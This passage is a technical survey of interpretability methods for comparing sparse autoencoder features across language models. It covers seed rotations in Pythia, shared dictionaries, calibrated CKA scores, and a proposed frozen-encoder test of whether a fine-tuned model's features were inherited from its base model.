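To test their looser version of universality, Lan and colleagues first paired features by correlation and then compared how the two sets of decoder directions are arranged. One of their measures, SVCCA, finds the linear combinations of each set that correlate best with each other. Another, RSA, checks whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. They count a score as meaningful if fewer than 5% of random pairings score as high.

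These scores cover only a selected subset of features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, which raised the scores significantly. They then kept only pairs that share a keyword among their top five tokens. Both filters are sensible ways to remove bad pairs, but because of them we can't infer from a high score what share of a dictionary's features have counterparts.

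Each of the four pairs in their main results also comes from a single developer: two sizes of Pythia, two generations of Gemma, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B. Models from one developer probably share much of their training data. The two Llama models have the same width and number of layers, so one could in principle descend from the other, and we could not tell from a high score whether it does.

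### Nine Pythias in nine coordinate frames

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, used nine public versions of Pythia-70m to test how the lack of a shared coordinate frame affects a dictionary. All nine have the same developer and architecture and were trained on the Pile, but each started from a different random seed.

McCann trained an SAE on the first model and applied it to the activations of the others. The score is explained variance, which is one minus the error in the earlier Qwen table, so it is negative when the SAE's reconstruction is worse than guessing the mean. The average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative in all but the earliest ones.

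The toy model shows how this can happen even if the features are the same. Rotating its activation space by ninety degrees turns the activation for "plaintiff" from $(2.0,\,2.0)$ into $(-2.0,\,2.0)$. If we apply the old dictionary, the encoder receives $(-2.5,\,2.0)$, and the legal feature gets

$$0.6\times(-2.5)+0.8\times 2.0-0.5=-0.4$$

which ReLU replaces by zero. The other two features are inactive too, so the reconstruction is just $(0.5,\,0)$, with a squared error of 10.25 instead of 0.25.

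McCann then looked for the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's:

$$R=\arg\min_{O^{\top}O=I}\lVert A_N\,O-A_1\rVert_F$$

Corresponding rows of $A_N$ and $A_1$ hold the two models' activations for the same token, with the means removed. Finding the rotation $R$ that best maps $A_N$ onto $A_1$ is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Its exact solution is $R=UV^{\top}$, where $U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition of $A_N^{\top}A_1$. After this rotation, the first model's dictionary explained 0.85 to 0.99 of the variance in the other models without retraining.

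Good reconstruction is weak evidence that all nine models have the same features in different positions. McCann also studied a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets, and its dictionary reconstructed random noise with a score of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same mean and covariance as real activations. The fitted rotation lines up the directions in which two models' activations vary most, and this alone could explain much of the recovery.

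A better test is whether individual features are active on the same tokens. McCann applied one dictionary to two Pythia models and correlated each feature's values:

| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation, by layer | 0.01–0.08 | 0.25–0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0–8% | 15–51% |

The rotation finds a real correspondence, since there was almost none before it. But most of the averages are too low to support McCann's claim that rotation accounts for most of the difference between seeds, and they are well below the 0.76 that Wang and colleagues found between seeds. The two tests used different models and different methods. Wang and colleagues trained new dictionaries for each model and matched each feature with its best counterpart, whereas McCann compared each feature only with itself.

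McCann also claims that the rotations look like random draws from all possible rotations. For any rotation in $d$ dimensions,

$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

where $I$ is the rotation that changes nothing and $\mathrm{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $R$. For a random rotation this sum is close to zero, so the distance should be about $\sqrt{2d}$. Pythia-70m has 512 entries, which gives 32.00, and the measured average was 31.99. This is good evidence that the nine models share no coordinate frame. It is weaker evidence that they differ *only* by a rotation, because a rotation fitted to two unrelated sets of activations would look random too.

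One of McCann's results doesn't fit this account. When each model had its own dictionary, the best decoder cosines between models averaged 0.91 to 0.93 without any rotation. If the frames are random relative to each other, the best of about 4,000 directions in 512 dimensions should reach only about 0.16. McCann says the decoders align while the encoders are rotated, but a decoder has to rebuild activations in its own model's frame, so its directions should rotate with them. Perhaps the SAEs all started from the same random values and many of their directions barely moved during training, though McCann does not test this. Until someone explains the result, a high decoder cosine is less reliable evidence of shared ancestry than the geometry suggests.

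In an accompanying post, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), McCann asks for particular scrutiny of the claim that the rotations are random, and notes that nobody has run the experiment on models with ten billion or more weights.

### Why a fitted map hides ancestry

Fitting a rotation between two models removes any difference between their coordinate frames, so the comparison can no longer use those frames to distinguish models that share a pretrained checkpoint from unrelated ones. More flexible maps remove even more of the differences between models.

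Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single set of numbered features for four base models of about a billion weights each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so a feature can have a different direction in each model. Training pushes the same features to activate in all four models on the same text, and it also rewards reconstructing one model's activations from another's feature values.

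To add a new model later, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything that belongs to the original four and train only an encoder and decoder for the newcomer. They did this for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is a further-trained version of one of the four, and for Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from a different developer. They then divided the variance that each model's shared features explained by the variance that an SAE trained only for that model explained. The ratio was 1.006 for the Llama model and 1.010 for Hunyuan. (It can exceed 1 because the dedicated SAE isn't perfect either.)

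Llama Instruct had no advantage from sharing a base model because the method learns every direction from scratch. Many of its features probably still lie in the same directions as in its base. Hunyuan's features could lie in any direction, but training can find them just as well.

Ognev and colleagues also measured how strongly a newcomer's feature values correlate with those of the original models. The median was 0.786 for Llama Instruct and 0.784 for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a partly different architecture. When they held out each of the four original models in turn and then added it back, the average was 0.785. These figures compare each newcomer with all the original models, so Llama Instruct could still match its own base more closely than it matches the others.

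Shared ancestry could have more effect on the score if the map between models were more restricted. When Ognev and colleagues used a linear map into one of the original models instead of training a new encoder and decoder, the ratio fell to 0.692 for Gemma 3 and 0.670 for Qwen3.5. Mapping both Llama Instruct and Hunyuan into the Llama base model this way would better test whether related models are easier to map onto each other.

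Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connect models through a shared space of ordinary vectors instead of sparse features. Each model has one linear map into the space and one out of it. To test this, they take one model's vector for a text and search for the same text among 3,600 vectors from another model. The search found the right text at least 99.6% of the time for OLMo-2-7B, which they added after freezing the shared space. It did so at least 99.9% of the time for ten more models, most of them related to the original models or from the same developers. These scores are too close to the maximum to show which models are related.

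Not every pair of models aligns this well. Before training, Kim and colleagues screened candidate models by fitting a linear map from each to Llama-3.2-3B. Each map identified either at least 90% of texts correctly or at most 5%, and the study included only the models that reached 90%. The high scores therefore come from a selected sample. But models from four other developers passed the screen, so passing isn't a sign of common ancestry.

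### The chance floor of a similarity score

CKA does not require fitting a map, but it ignores rotations and therefore the coordinate frame. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the minimum CKA score expected by chance also depends on the size of the models.

One cause is the width of the models, meaning the number of entries in each activation. Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ contain unrelated random noise, with $n$ examples each and widths $d_x$ and $d_y$. We might expect their covariances to be near zero, but there are $d_x d_y$ of them and each is slightly off by chance. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for noise of unit variance, the expected sum of their squares is

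$$\frac{d_x\,d_y}{n-1}$$

If both widths are $d$ and the noise is spread evenly over all directions, dividing by the normalising terms in CKA gives a floor of roughly

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 examples, the floor on the similarity score is 0.2 for a width of 256, 0.5 for a width of 1,024, and 0.8 for a width of 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the floor, so researchers have to measure it for each comparison.

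The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer models allow 2,304, so the deeper pair will tend to have a higher best score by luck alone.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep $X$ fixed, shuffle the rows of $Y$ so that each text in one model is paired with a random text in the other, and calculate the score again. After 200 shuffles they choose a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the original score $s$:

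$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, with invented numbers, a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 give a calibrated score of 0.20. If the study reports the best layer pair, it applies each shuffle to all the layers together and records the best shuffled score, so that the threshold also accounts for the search across layer pairs.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models, following earlier work by Huh and colleagues. Raw CKA with the vision models rose as the language models became more capable, with a correlation of 0.86, but calibration reduced the correlation to 0.45. A second measure, which counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, kept a correlation with capability of about 0.85 after calibration. The score expected by chance on this measure is only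 about 0.01 for 1,024 examples, whatever the models' width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

Calibrating CKA does not make it a test of ancestry. Shuffling gives the score expected if the two models' representations were unrelated, but separately trained models that process the same text will usually score higher than that. A test of ancestry needs a higher baseline, the score that separately trained models of similar design reach on the same text.

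Width may also help explain why untrained models had a higher CKA than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612) in *Convergence Without Understanding*. The study used 800 problems, and one of its models, Gemma-2-9B, has a width of 3,584. The formula above gives a floor of 0.82 for two models of that width. Untrained models probably spread their activations more evenly than trained ones, which would raise their floor. Calibrated scores for both groups would show how much of the gap the higher floor explains.

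The CKA score also depends on which problems and layers are compared. For the five problems that all the models solved, CKA was 0.912, but almost any two models would score highly with five examples and thousands of entries. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before the point where a simple classifier could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after it.

In research on model provenance, by contrast, training raised the similarity between models. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a raw score combines the effects of chance, architecture and learning, and training can reduce the first two while increasing the third. *Convergence Without Understanding* used the last token of each problem and did not subtract a chance floor. Other texts, tokens, layers or measures could easily change which effect is larger.

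### What unaligned comparison can reveal

Provenance researchers try to establish whether one released model derives from another, for example because a company has fine-tuned someone else's model and presented it as its own. Unrelated models can score above a published similarity threshold for relatedness. In one comparison, two separately trained Pythia-1.4b models scored 0.798, while a base model and its fine-tune scored 0.771, so any threshold low enough to include the second pair would also include the first.

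Unaligned comparison has a better chance, because it leaves each model in its own coordinate frame. The table below combines McCann's results with Sweeney's from the previous section, and shows the variance explained when a dictionary trained on one model is applied to another:

| Pair | Relationship | Left in place | After fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Base and Math | Same lineage | 0.33 | −0.12 |
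| Bracket model, steps 30,000 and 58,000 | Same training run | 0.90–0.95 | 0.98–0.999 |
| Pythia-70m, steps 3,000 and 143,000 | Same training run | −0.86 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-70m, different seeds | Separately trained | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85–0.99 |

After rotation, the separately trained Pythias score higher than two of the three related pairs, so the aligned score can't be used as a sign of ancestry. The unaligned score is more informative, but separately trained models still reached 0.75 at one layer. A positive score is therefore evidence of ancestry only if it is clearly higher than the scores of unrelated models at the same layer.

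A low score doesn't rule out common ancestry either. The two Pythia checkpoints come from the same training run, yet the dictionary failed completely. However, the earlier checkpoint was only 2% of the way through training, and fine-tuning usually starts from the end of pretraining. The bracket model's two later checkpoints are probably a better guide to how a base model compares with a lightly fine-tuned version of it.

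A fitted rotation can also be informative in itself, apart from the score it produces. Between the two Pythia checkpoints, $\lVert R-I\rVert_F$ was 16.81, so the earlier formula gives $\mathrm{tr}(R)\approx 371$. Dividing by the 512 diagonal entries gives an average cosine of 0.72 between each coordinate direction and its rotated version. Between different seeds, the average was 0.0006. The rotation therefore preserves evidence that the checkpoints are related, even though the dictionary didn't transfer.

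McCann warns that this is one measurement from one layer of one model. The method can also miss a shared frame. At the input of the bracket model, the distance between checkpoints was 10.4, close to the 11.3 expected for a random rotation, even though the dictionary transferred well there. The activations there probably use only some of the directions, which leaves the fitted rotation arbitrary in the rest. Sweeney's self-match rates come from a similar idea.

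Models can share part of a coordinate frame without sharing a whole checkpoint. McCann trained some of the bracket models with identical frozen input and output weights but separate layers in between. Adding one model's vector for nesting depth to the others had almost the same effect as in the original model (1.02 times as strong at one setting), because the shared output weights fix that direction. A vector for another signal, which depended mostly on the separate layers, did not transfer properly. A developer who reuses only another model's token embeddings could therefore also produce some similarity that is measurable without aligning the two models.

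Someone who wants to conceal a model's origin can defeat unaligned comparison by relabelling its entries, as Sweeney did. Tests on the weights, which a later section covers, can be designed to allow for this. If nobody has tampered with the models, a shared frame is strong evidence that some of their weights have a common origin, which no aligned score can provide. But it doesn't tell us where a particular feature came from, because siblings' frames match whether they inherited the feature or both acquired it after branching. To separate those cases, we have to look for the feature in the base model.

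## How does running the base model through a fine-tuned model's dictionary measure inheritance?

If a fine-tuned model A inherited its legal feature, the base model should already have that feature, represented by the same direction and active on the same kinds of text. The two models share a coordinate frame, so we can check this by applying the encoder that finds the feature in A to the base model's activations.

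### The procedure

1. Train an SAE on A's residual-stream activations at one layer. Its training text should include material like A's fine-tuning data, because an SAE cannot learn a feature that its text never activates.
2. Run A and the base model on identical tokens, taken from text that the SAE did not train on.
3. Record both models' activations at the SAE's layer.
4. Encode both sets of activations with A's encoder, keeping its weights frozen.
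5. For each feature, compare its values in A with its values in the base model, token by token.

The encoder has to stay frozen so that any difference between the two series comes from the models. If we retrained it on the base model, it could learn to find the feature in a new direction, as SharedSAE's new encoders did even for an unrelated model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses frozen SAEs for the same reason, but transfers them the other way, from a Gemma 3 model to four further fine-tuned versions of it.

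Let $a_t$ be the feature's value on token $t$ in A, and $b_t$ its value on the same token in the base model. The inheritance score is their Pearson correlation:

$$s=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t-\bar b)^2}}$$

Two other quantities help interpret it. The firing share is the fraction of tokens with $a_t>0$ that also have $b_t>0$. The loss of reconstruction quality is the SAE's error on the base model minus its error on A, where error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), as in Sweeney's Qwen comparison.

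The loss of reconstruction quality is the weakest evidence of the three measures, and it describes the whole dictionary rather than one feature, as the inheritance score and the firing share do. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values. When SAE reconstructions replace the model's real activations, the model predicts the next token about as well with the partly random SAEs as with the ordinary ones. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well without having learned meaningful features.

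Searches found no published study that runs exactly this test. In an online comment, the interpretability researcher Taras Kutsyk discusses its central step, applying the encoder from an instruction-tuned model's SAE to the base model, but doesn't carry it out. The closest published experiment is in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* by Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), who trained an SAE on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and measured how strongly each feature's direction was present in the base model, using a method described below. The full procedure combines published parts like these.

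### One feature on six tokens

Suppose that the toy SAE from earlier belongs to A. Its legal feature has the value

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.6\,(x_1-0.5)+0.8\,x_2-0.5\big)$$

for an activation $(x_1,\,x_2)$. The table applies this formula to both models on six tokens, with invented activations.

| Token | Activation in A | Value in A | Activation in base | Value in base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0.5, 0.4) | 0 |
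| plaintiff | (2.0, 2.0) | 2.0 | (2.0, 1.5) | 1.6 |
| hereinafter | (3.0, 2.5) | 3.0 | (2.0, 2.5) | 2.4 |
| Smith | (1.0, 0) | 0 | (1.0, 0.1) | 0 |
| sued | (0.8, 0.9) | 0.4 | (0.8, 0.3) | 0 |
| Monday | (2.5, −1.0) | 0 | (2.4, −1.0) | 0 |

The means are 0.9 in A and 0.67 in the base model. The products of the deviations add up to 6.80, and the squared deviations add up to 8.30 and 5.65, so

$$s=\frac{6.80}{\sqrt{8.30\times 5.65}}\approx 0.99$$

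The firing share is only 2/3, because the feature is active on "sued" in A but just misses its threshold in the base model. This miss barely lowers the correlation, since the value in A was small. The correlation is also unaffected by the base model's values on "plaintiff" and "hereinafter" being 20% lower. A high correlation with a low firing share suggests that the base model already had the feature and fine-tuning extended it to weaker cases.

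If a feature is never active in the base model, its values there have no variance, so the correlation is undefined. The sensible convention is to record a score of 0 and note the reason.

### Why use the fine-tuned model's dictionary?

A dictionary trained on the base model has no entry for a feature that fine-tuning created. Suppose A has learned a new feature for requests it should refuse. When we apply the base dictionary to A, the features for danger, apologies and instructions may all become more active on such requests, and we could easily mistake the new feature for a recombination of old ones. A dictionary trained on A can have an entry for the refusal feature, and we can check whether that entry is active in the base model.

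*Feature Drift* applies base dictionaries to chat models and finds that they reconstruct base and chat activations about equally well. It argues that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts rather than learning new ones. In its case study of refusal, some base features shift and become active on harmful instructions. This is good evidence that old features take part in refusal, but a new feature could also be involved, and the base dictionary would have no entry for it. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, suggests that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features but also adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for next-token prediction.

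Dumas and colleagues tried both directions and found that the features that looked most specific to the chat model were highly interpretable when they came from the chat model's SAE, but not from the base model's. This favours using the fine-tuned model's dictionary, although they point out that the base SAE may have been too small or undertrained.

They also note that the chat model's SAE makes it hard to detect an old feature that the chat model uses in new contexts. The firing share helps if we calculate it separately for different kinds of text. Suppose A's legal feature is active on court documents and, since fine-tuning, also on refund policies. If the share is 0.95 on court documents and 0.05 on refund policies, A inherited the feature but learned to use it more widely.

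### Why not align the models first?

A fitted rotation hides shared ancestry, as the Pythia comparisons showed, and an inherited feature should be readable without one.

Fitting a map can also make a feature look inherited when it isn't. A general linear map between two models of width 1,536 has more than a million adjustable numbers, so it can combine several of the base model's directions into an approximation of A's new feature. The score would then depend on how flexible the map is. But multiplying all base activations by a single number is safe because it cannot change their directions.

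### Setting the threshold with controls

Interpreting a score of 0.4 requires knowing what the same dictionary yields when there is no inheritance. The easiest control is to shuffle the tokens, pairing A's value on each token with the base model's value on another token chosen at random. The average correlation should then be close to zero. Shuffling also gives the firing share's chance level, which is the fraction of all tokens on which the feature is active in the base model.

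Rare features can appear correlated by chance. If a feature is active on ten of 100,000 tokens in each model, with equal activation values, a single accidental overlap produces a correlation of about 0.1. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* leaves out features that are active on fewer than 100 tokens, which is a reasonable minimum here too.

As with CKA, the shuffling test is easy to pass. When Lan and colleagues compared Gemma-1-2B with its instruction-tuned version, properly paired features had an SVCCA score of 0.84 and randomly paired ones had a score of 0.008. A score well below 0.84 would still be far above chance.

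A stricter control is to rotate the base model's activations at random before encoding them. This preserves the activations' arrangement relative to each other but destroys the coordinate frame the models share. If the legal feature still scores well, the shared direction can't be the reason. It is best to rotate only the deviations from the mean activation and then add the mean back, because moving the mean may be enough to make features stop activating. *Neighbor Crowding* uses a similar control when it compares two dictionaries. After a random rotation of one, no pair of features reached a cosine of 0.7.

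Rotations require no new model runs, so a researcher can try a hundred of them and set a separate threshold for each feature. If only 1% of rotated scores exceed each threshold, about 164 features in a dictionary of 16,384 will still pass by chance.

Real unrelated models may score higher than a random rotation, as the Pythias' high unaligned score at one layer suggests. The controls should therefore include an unrelated model with the same tokenizer and width, since the encoder only accepts vectors of one length. For fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the separately pretrained Qwen2-1.5B is a good control.

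We also need a ceiling, the score we would expect if fine-tuning had not changed the feature. To estimate it, the researcher splits A's data in two, trains the main SAE on one half and a second SAE on the other, runs both on fresh text from A, and correlates each feature with its best partner. This is more realistic than encoding A's activations twice with the same encoder, which always gives a correlation of 1 regardless of the SAE's imperfections. *Neighbor Crowding* made a similar comparison between SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts. Matched stable features had a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches and random features of similar frequency had at most 0.03. The researcher can also use the held-out half to measure how well the main SAE reconstructs A on unseen text, which is the baseline for the loss of reconstruction quality.

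Suppose, with invented numbers, that the legal feature scores 0.01 with shuffled tokens, 0.06 with a rotated base model and 0.12 with an unrelated model, and has a ceiling of 0.90. A score of 0.86 in the real base model would mean A inherited the feature almost unchanged. A score of 0.35 is well above every control but far from the ceiling, so the base model probably had a looser version that fine-tuning reshaped. A single cut-off would hide how this feature differs from one that scores 0.12.

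### Features that score high for other reasons

Features that are active on a large part of all text may mainly track something general, such as a token's position or the overall size of its activation. The base model will have much the same pattern, whatever finer distinction the feature makes in A. The firing share is particularly misleading for these dense features, because a feature active on 60% of tokens in the base model will have a firing share of about 0.6 even if the two series are unrelated. It makes sense to report separately any features active on more than, say, a tenth of tokens, and to compare each firing share with its shuffled value.

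Features for a single token cause a subtler problem. Suppose that A's feature responds to "party" in contracts but not in birthday invitations, while the same direction in the base model responds to "party" everywhere. The test text has 100,000 tokens, including 180 uses of "party" in contracts and 20 in invitations. If the feature has the same value whenever it is active, the correlation is about

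$$\frac{180}{\sqrt{180\times 200}}\approx 0.95$$

The score is high even though the base model did not distinguish between the two uses, and that distinction may be what fine-tuning added.

We can find such features by measuring how varied their tokens are. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use token entropy for this. If $p_v$ is the fraction of a feature's active tokens that are the vocabulary item $v$, then

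$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$$

A feature that is active only on "party" has an entropy of 0, and one that is active equally often on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. The remedy for low-entropy features is to recalculate the correlation using only occurrences of the same token. In the example, the base model's value is the same on all 200 uses of "party", so it can't predict which of them activate the feature in A.

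### Activation size and chat templates

Fine-tuning can change the overall size of a model's activations, but the encoder's thresholds stay fixed. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that activations are larger in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the base model. An encoder trained on the chat model may therefore miss weak activations of a feature in the base model.

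In the toy model, shrinking A's activation for "plaintiff" by 10%, from $(2.0,\,2.0)$ to $(1.8,\,1.8)$, lowers the legal feature's value by 14%, from 2.0 to 1.72, because the bias of −0.5 stays the same. The weaker value on "sued" drops by 30%, from 0.4 to 0.28. With a TopK encoder, the legal feature may also disappear in the base model simply because other features are larger there.

One remedy is to multiply all of the base model's activations by a single number so that their average length matches A's. Another is to compare the feature's values before the ReLU or TopK step sets some of them to zero.

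Dumas and colleagues avoid the thresholds altogether with latent scaling. They take the feature's values in the fine-tuned model, $f$, and its decoder direction, $d$, and find the multiple of this contribution that best fits a model's activations:

$$\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_t\lVert \beta f_t\,d-x_t\rVert^2=\frac{\sum_t f_t\,(d\cdot x_t)}{\lVert d\rVert^2\sum_t f_t^2}$$

Latent scaling calculates $\beta$ for both models and takes the ratio $\nu=\beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{fine-tuned}}$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. For the six tokens above, $\beta$ is 1.12 in the base model and 1.33 in A, so $\nu\approx 0.84$. Unlike the correlation, this ratio reflects the feature's lower strength in the base model. But latent scaling uses only A's pattern of activity, so it gives little information about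 how the feature behaves in the base model on tokens where it is inactive in A.

Chat templates also complicate the measurement, because they mark the start and end of each turn with special tokens that a base model may have had little or no training on. *Gemma Scope* leaves the tokens that introduce the user's turn out of SAE training for its instruction-tuned model, because they have much larger norms than other tokens and are the same in every document. The safest approach is to calculate the main score on plain text and score formatted conversations separately, with the template tokens in their own group. We should not discard the template tokens, because Minder and colleagues found that they play an important role in many chat-specific features.

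### Massive activations

In many language models, a few tokens have enormous values in a few entries of their activations. These massive activations often occur at the first token of a text. They help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attention heads attend to regardless of their meaning.

One such token can determine the inheritance score. Suppose a feature's values in the two models are unrelated on 999 ordinary tokens, with a standard deviation of 1, but both are 100 above their means on one outlier token. The outlier adds about $100^2/1000=10$ to the covariance and to each variance, so the correlation is roughly $10/11\approx 0.91$.

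Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that reconstruction quality suffers in the same way. In the middle layers of the ten models they tested, 70–99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). If PC1's share of the variance is $w$, the total error is

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}=w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

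SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so if PC1 accounts for a fraction $w$ of the variance, the error on everything else is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported error. In GPT-2, PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance, so an SAE that explains 99.6% of the total leaves about $0.4\%\times 33\approx 13\%$ of the rest unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total but left 33% of the rest unexplained. A base model could therefore lack most of A's features and still show almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

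Some features mainly reconstruct PC1. Delisle and Tan call them tiles and found 38–106 per model, about 1% of active features. Different SAEs for the same model use different tiles, and in the worst-affected models tiles look more important than almost any other features. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE trained from a different random seed. A researcher who tests inheritance only on the "most important" features could end up testing mostly tiles.

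The simplest remedy is to remove tokens with unusually large activations. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this for several pairs of models in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, and never removed more than about 0.2% of tokens. But the outliers sometimes differed between the two models. In the base version of Qwen1.5-0.5B, every outlier was the special token that begins a text, while in the chat version 71% were other tokens among the first ten. We should therefore exclude a token from both series if it is an outlier in either model.

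Delisle and Tan found that dropping the first position reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. For models like Qwen, they subtract the PC1 component from the activations, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In an inheritance test, we would subtract A's PC1 from both models' activations before encoding them, and measure reconstruction quality only on the rest.

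### When a low score does not mean a new feature

Kutsyk points out that the test is one-sided. If A's feature activates in a similar pattern in the base model, the base model already had it. But if the feature is inactive there, it may be new, or it may have had a different direction before fine-tuning.

If fine-tuning rotated only the legal feature by ninety degrees, the score would be near zero even if the base model already recognised legal language. To check for this, we can train a separate SAE on the base model and look for a feature that is active on the same tokens as A's, whatever its direction. If a base feature's activity correlates at 0.9 with that of A's legal feature, the feature moved during fine-tuning and is not new.

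Failure to find a matching feature in the base model's SAE is still weak evidence that the feature wasn't inherited, because that SAE may not have recovered every feature of the base model, or may have split this one into several narrower features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) deals with a similar problem in vision models by adding up to eight features together, choosing at each step the one that most improves the fit to the original feature. With enough features to choose from, some combination may fit by luck, so we should check the chosen combination on text that wasn't used to choose it.

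Features that a crosscoder marks as new are often inherited. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one list of features for two models together, with a separate direction for each model. A feature looks new if its direction in the base model has zero length. Minder and colleagues trained a standard crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Latent scaling showed that most of them were also present in the base model's activations. In some cases the training penalty had shrunk a weak base direction to zero, and in others the crosscoder had used a combination of other features to represent the same feature in the base model.

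### A direction that the base model does not use

A high score shows that we can read the legal feature from the base model's activations, but not that the base model's later layers use it. The direction might have been a by-product of pretraining that later layers didn't use until fine-tuning changed them.

Finding out requires an intervention such as ablation, in which we subtract the feature's contribution, $z_i d_i$, from the activation on every token and run the rest of the model on what remains. We can do this in both models and compare how much their next-token predictions change. If the ablation changes A's predictions on legal text but not the base model's, A inherited the representation but not its use.

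Li made a comparison of this kind between matched features from two SAEs of the same vision model. A pair passes if

$$\frac{\sum\lVert \delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\le 0.25$$

where $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the changes in the model's output when one feature or the other is ablated. Depending on the model, layer and SAE size, 12–70% of matched pairs passed. No pair passed if the second SAE had random directions or if Li shuffled the matches. Features can point the same way and still have different effects, for example because they are active on different parts of an image.

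Li could usually predict which pairs would pass by comparing what the two features add at their own layer, without running the later layers. This shortcut is less reliable for a base model and its fine-tune because their later layers differ. In the six-token example, the squared differences between the two series sum to 0.68, and the squared values in A sum to 13.16. The ratio, 0.05, is well below Li's limit, but the feature could still affect the two models' predictions quite differently.

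An ablation with no effect is not conclusive either, because other features may carry the same information. With tiles, a large effect also does not show that the model uses the particular feature removed. Delisle and Tan found evidence that removing one tile does damage mainly because several tiles had been cancelling each other's side effects.

Dumas and colleagues ran a causal test on features that latent scaling had marked as mostly new. They added these features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's normal output. Features from the chat model's SAE closed only about 10–20% of the gap, while features from an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations closed 40–60%. The features that look new in A's dictionary may therefore account for only a small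 part of what fine-tuning changed.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

The inheritance test uses a single dictionary, and a different random start would have produced a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured the 30% overlap mentioned earlier in SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B. They match features one-to-one twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and count a feature as shared if it gets the same partner both times with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

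Smaller SAEs have more features in common, but many features are still not shared. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and when Paulo and Belrose compared nine such SAEs, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features were interpretable. For example, one SAE had a feature for definite articles and other common words in legal language, such as disclaimers and court documents. The feature matched to it in another SAE was for punctuation and short connecting words, and the two had a similarity of 0.27.

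This instability changes which features receive a score. One dictionary for A might have a general legal feature that the base model shares, while another splits legal language into court citations and contract terms, with different scores for each. The proportion of inherited features could therefore differ between dictionaries even if the models stay the same. The instability doesn't distort the score of any one feature, because the same encoder processes activations from both models.

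The remedy is to train several dictionaries on A and see which features recur. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each feature would have a similar one in another SAE. The average was about 0.75, and most features recurred either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable features were active less often and responded more to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones.

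Gerasimov and colleagues found, however, that the directions of unstable features lie in a subspace that is largely the same from one SAE to the next, although each SAE divides it up differently. A low inheritance score for these features may therefore mean little, because the base model could use the same subspace even if no individual direction matches.

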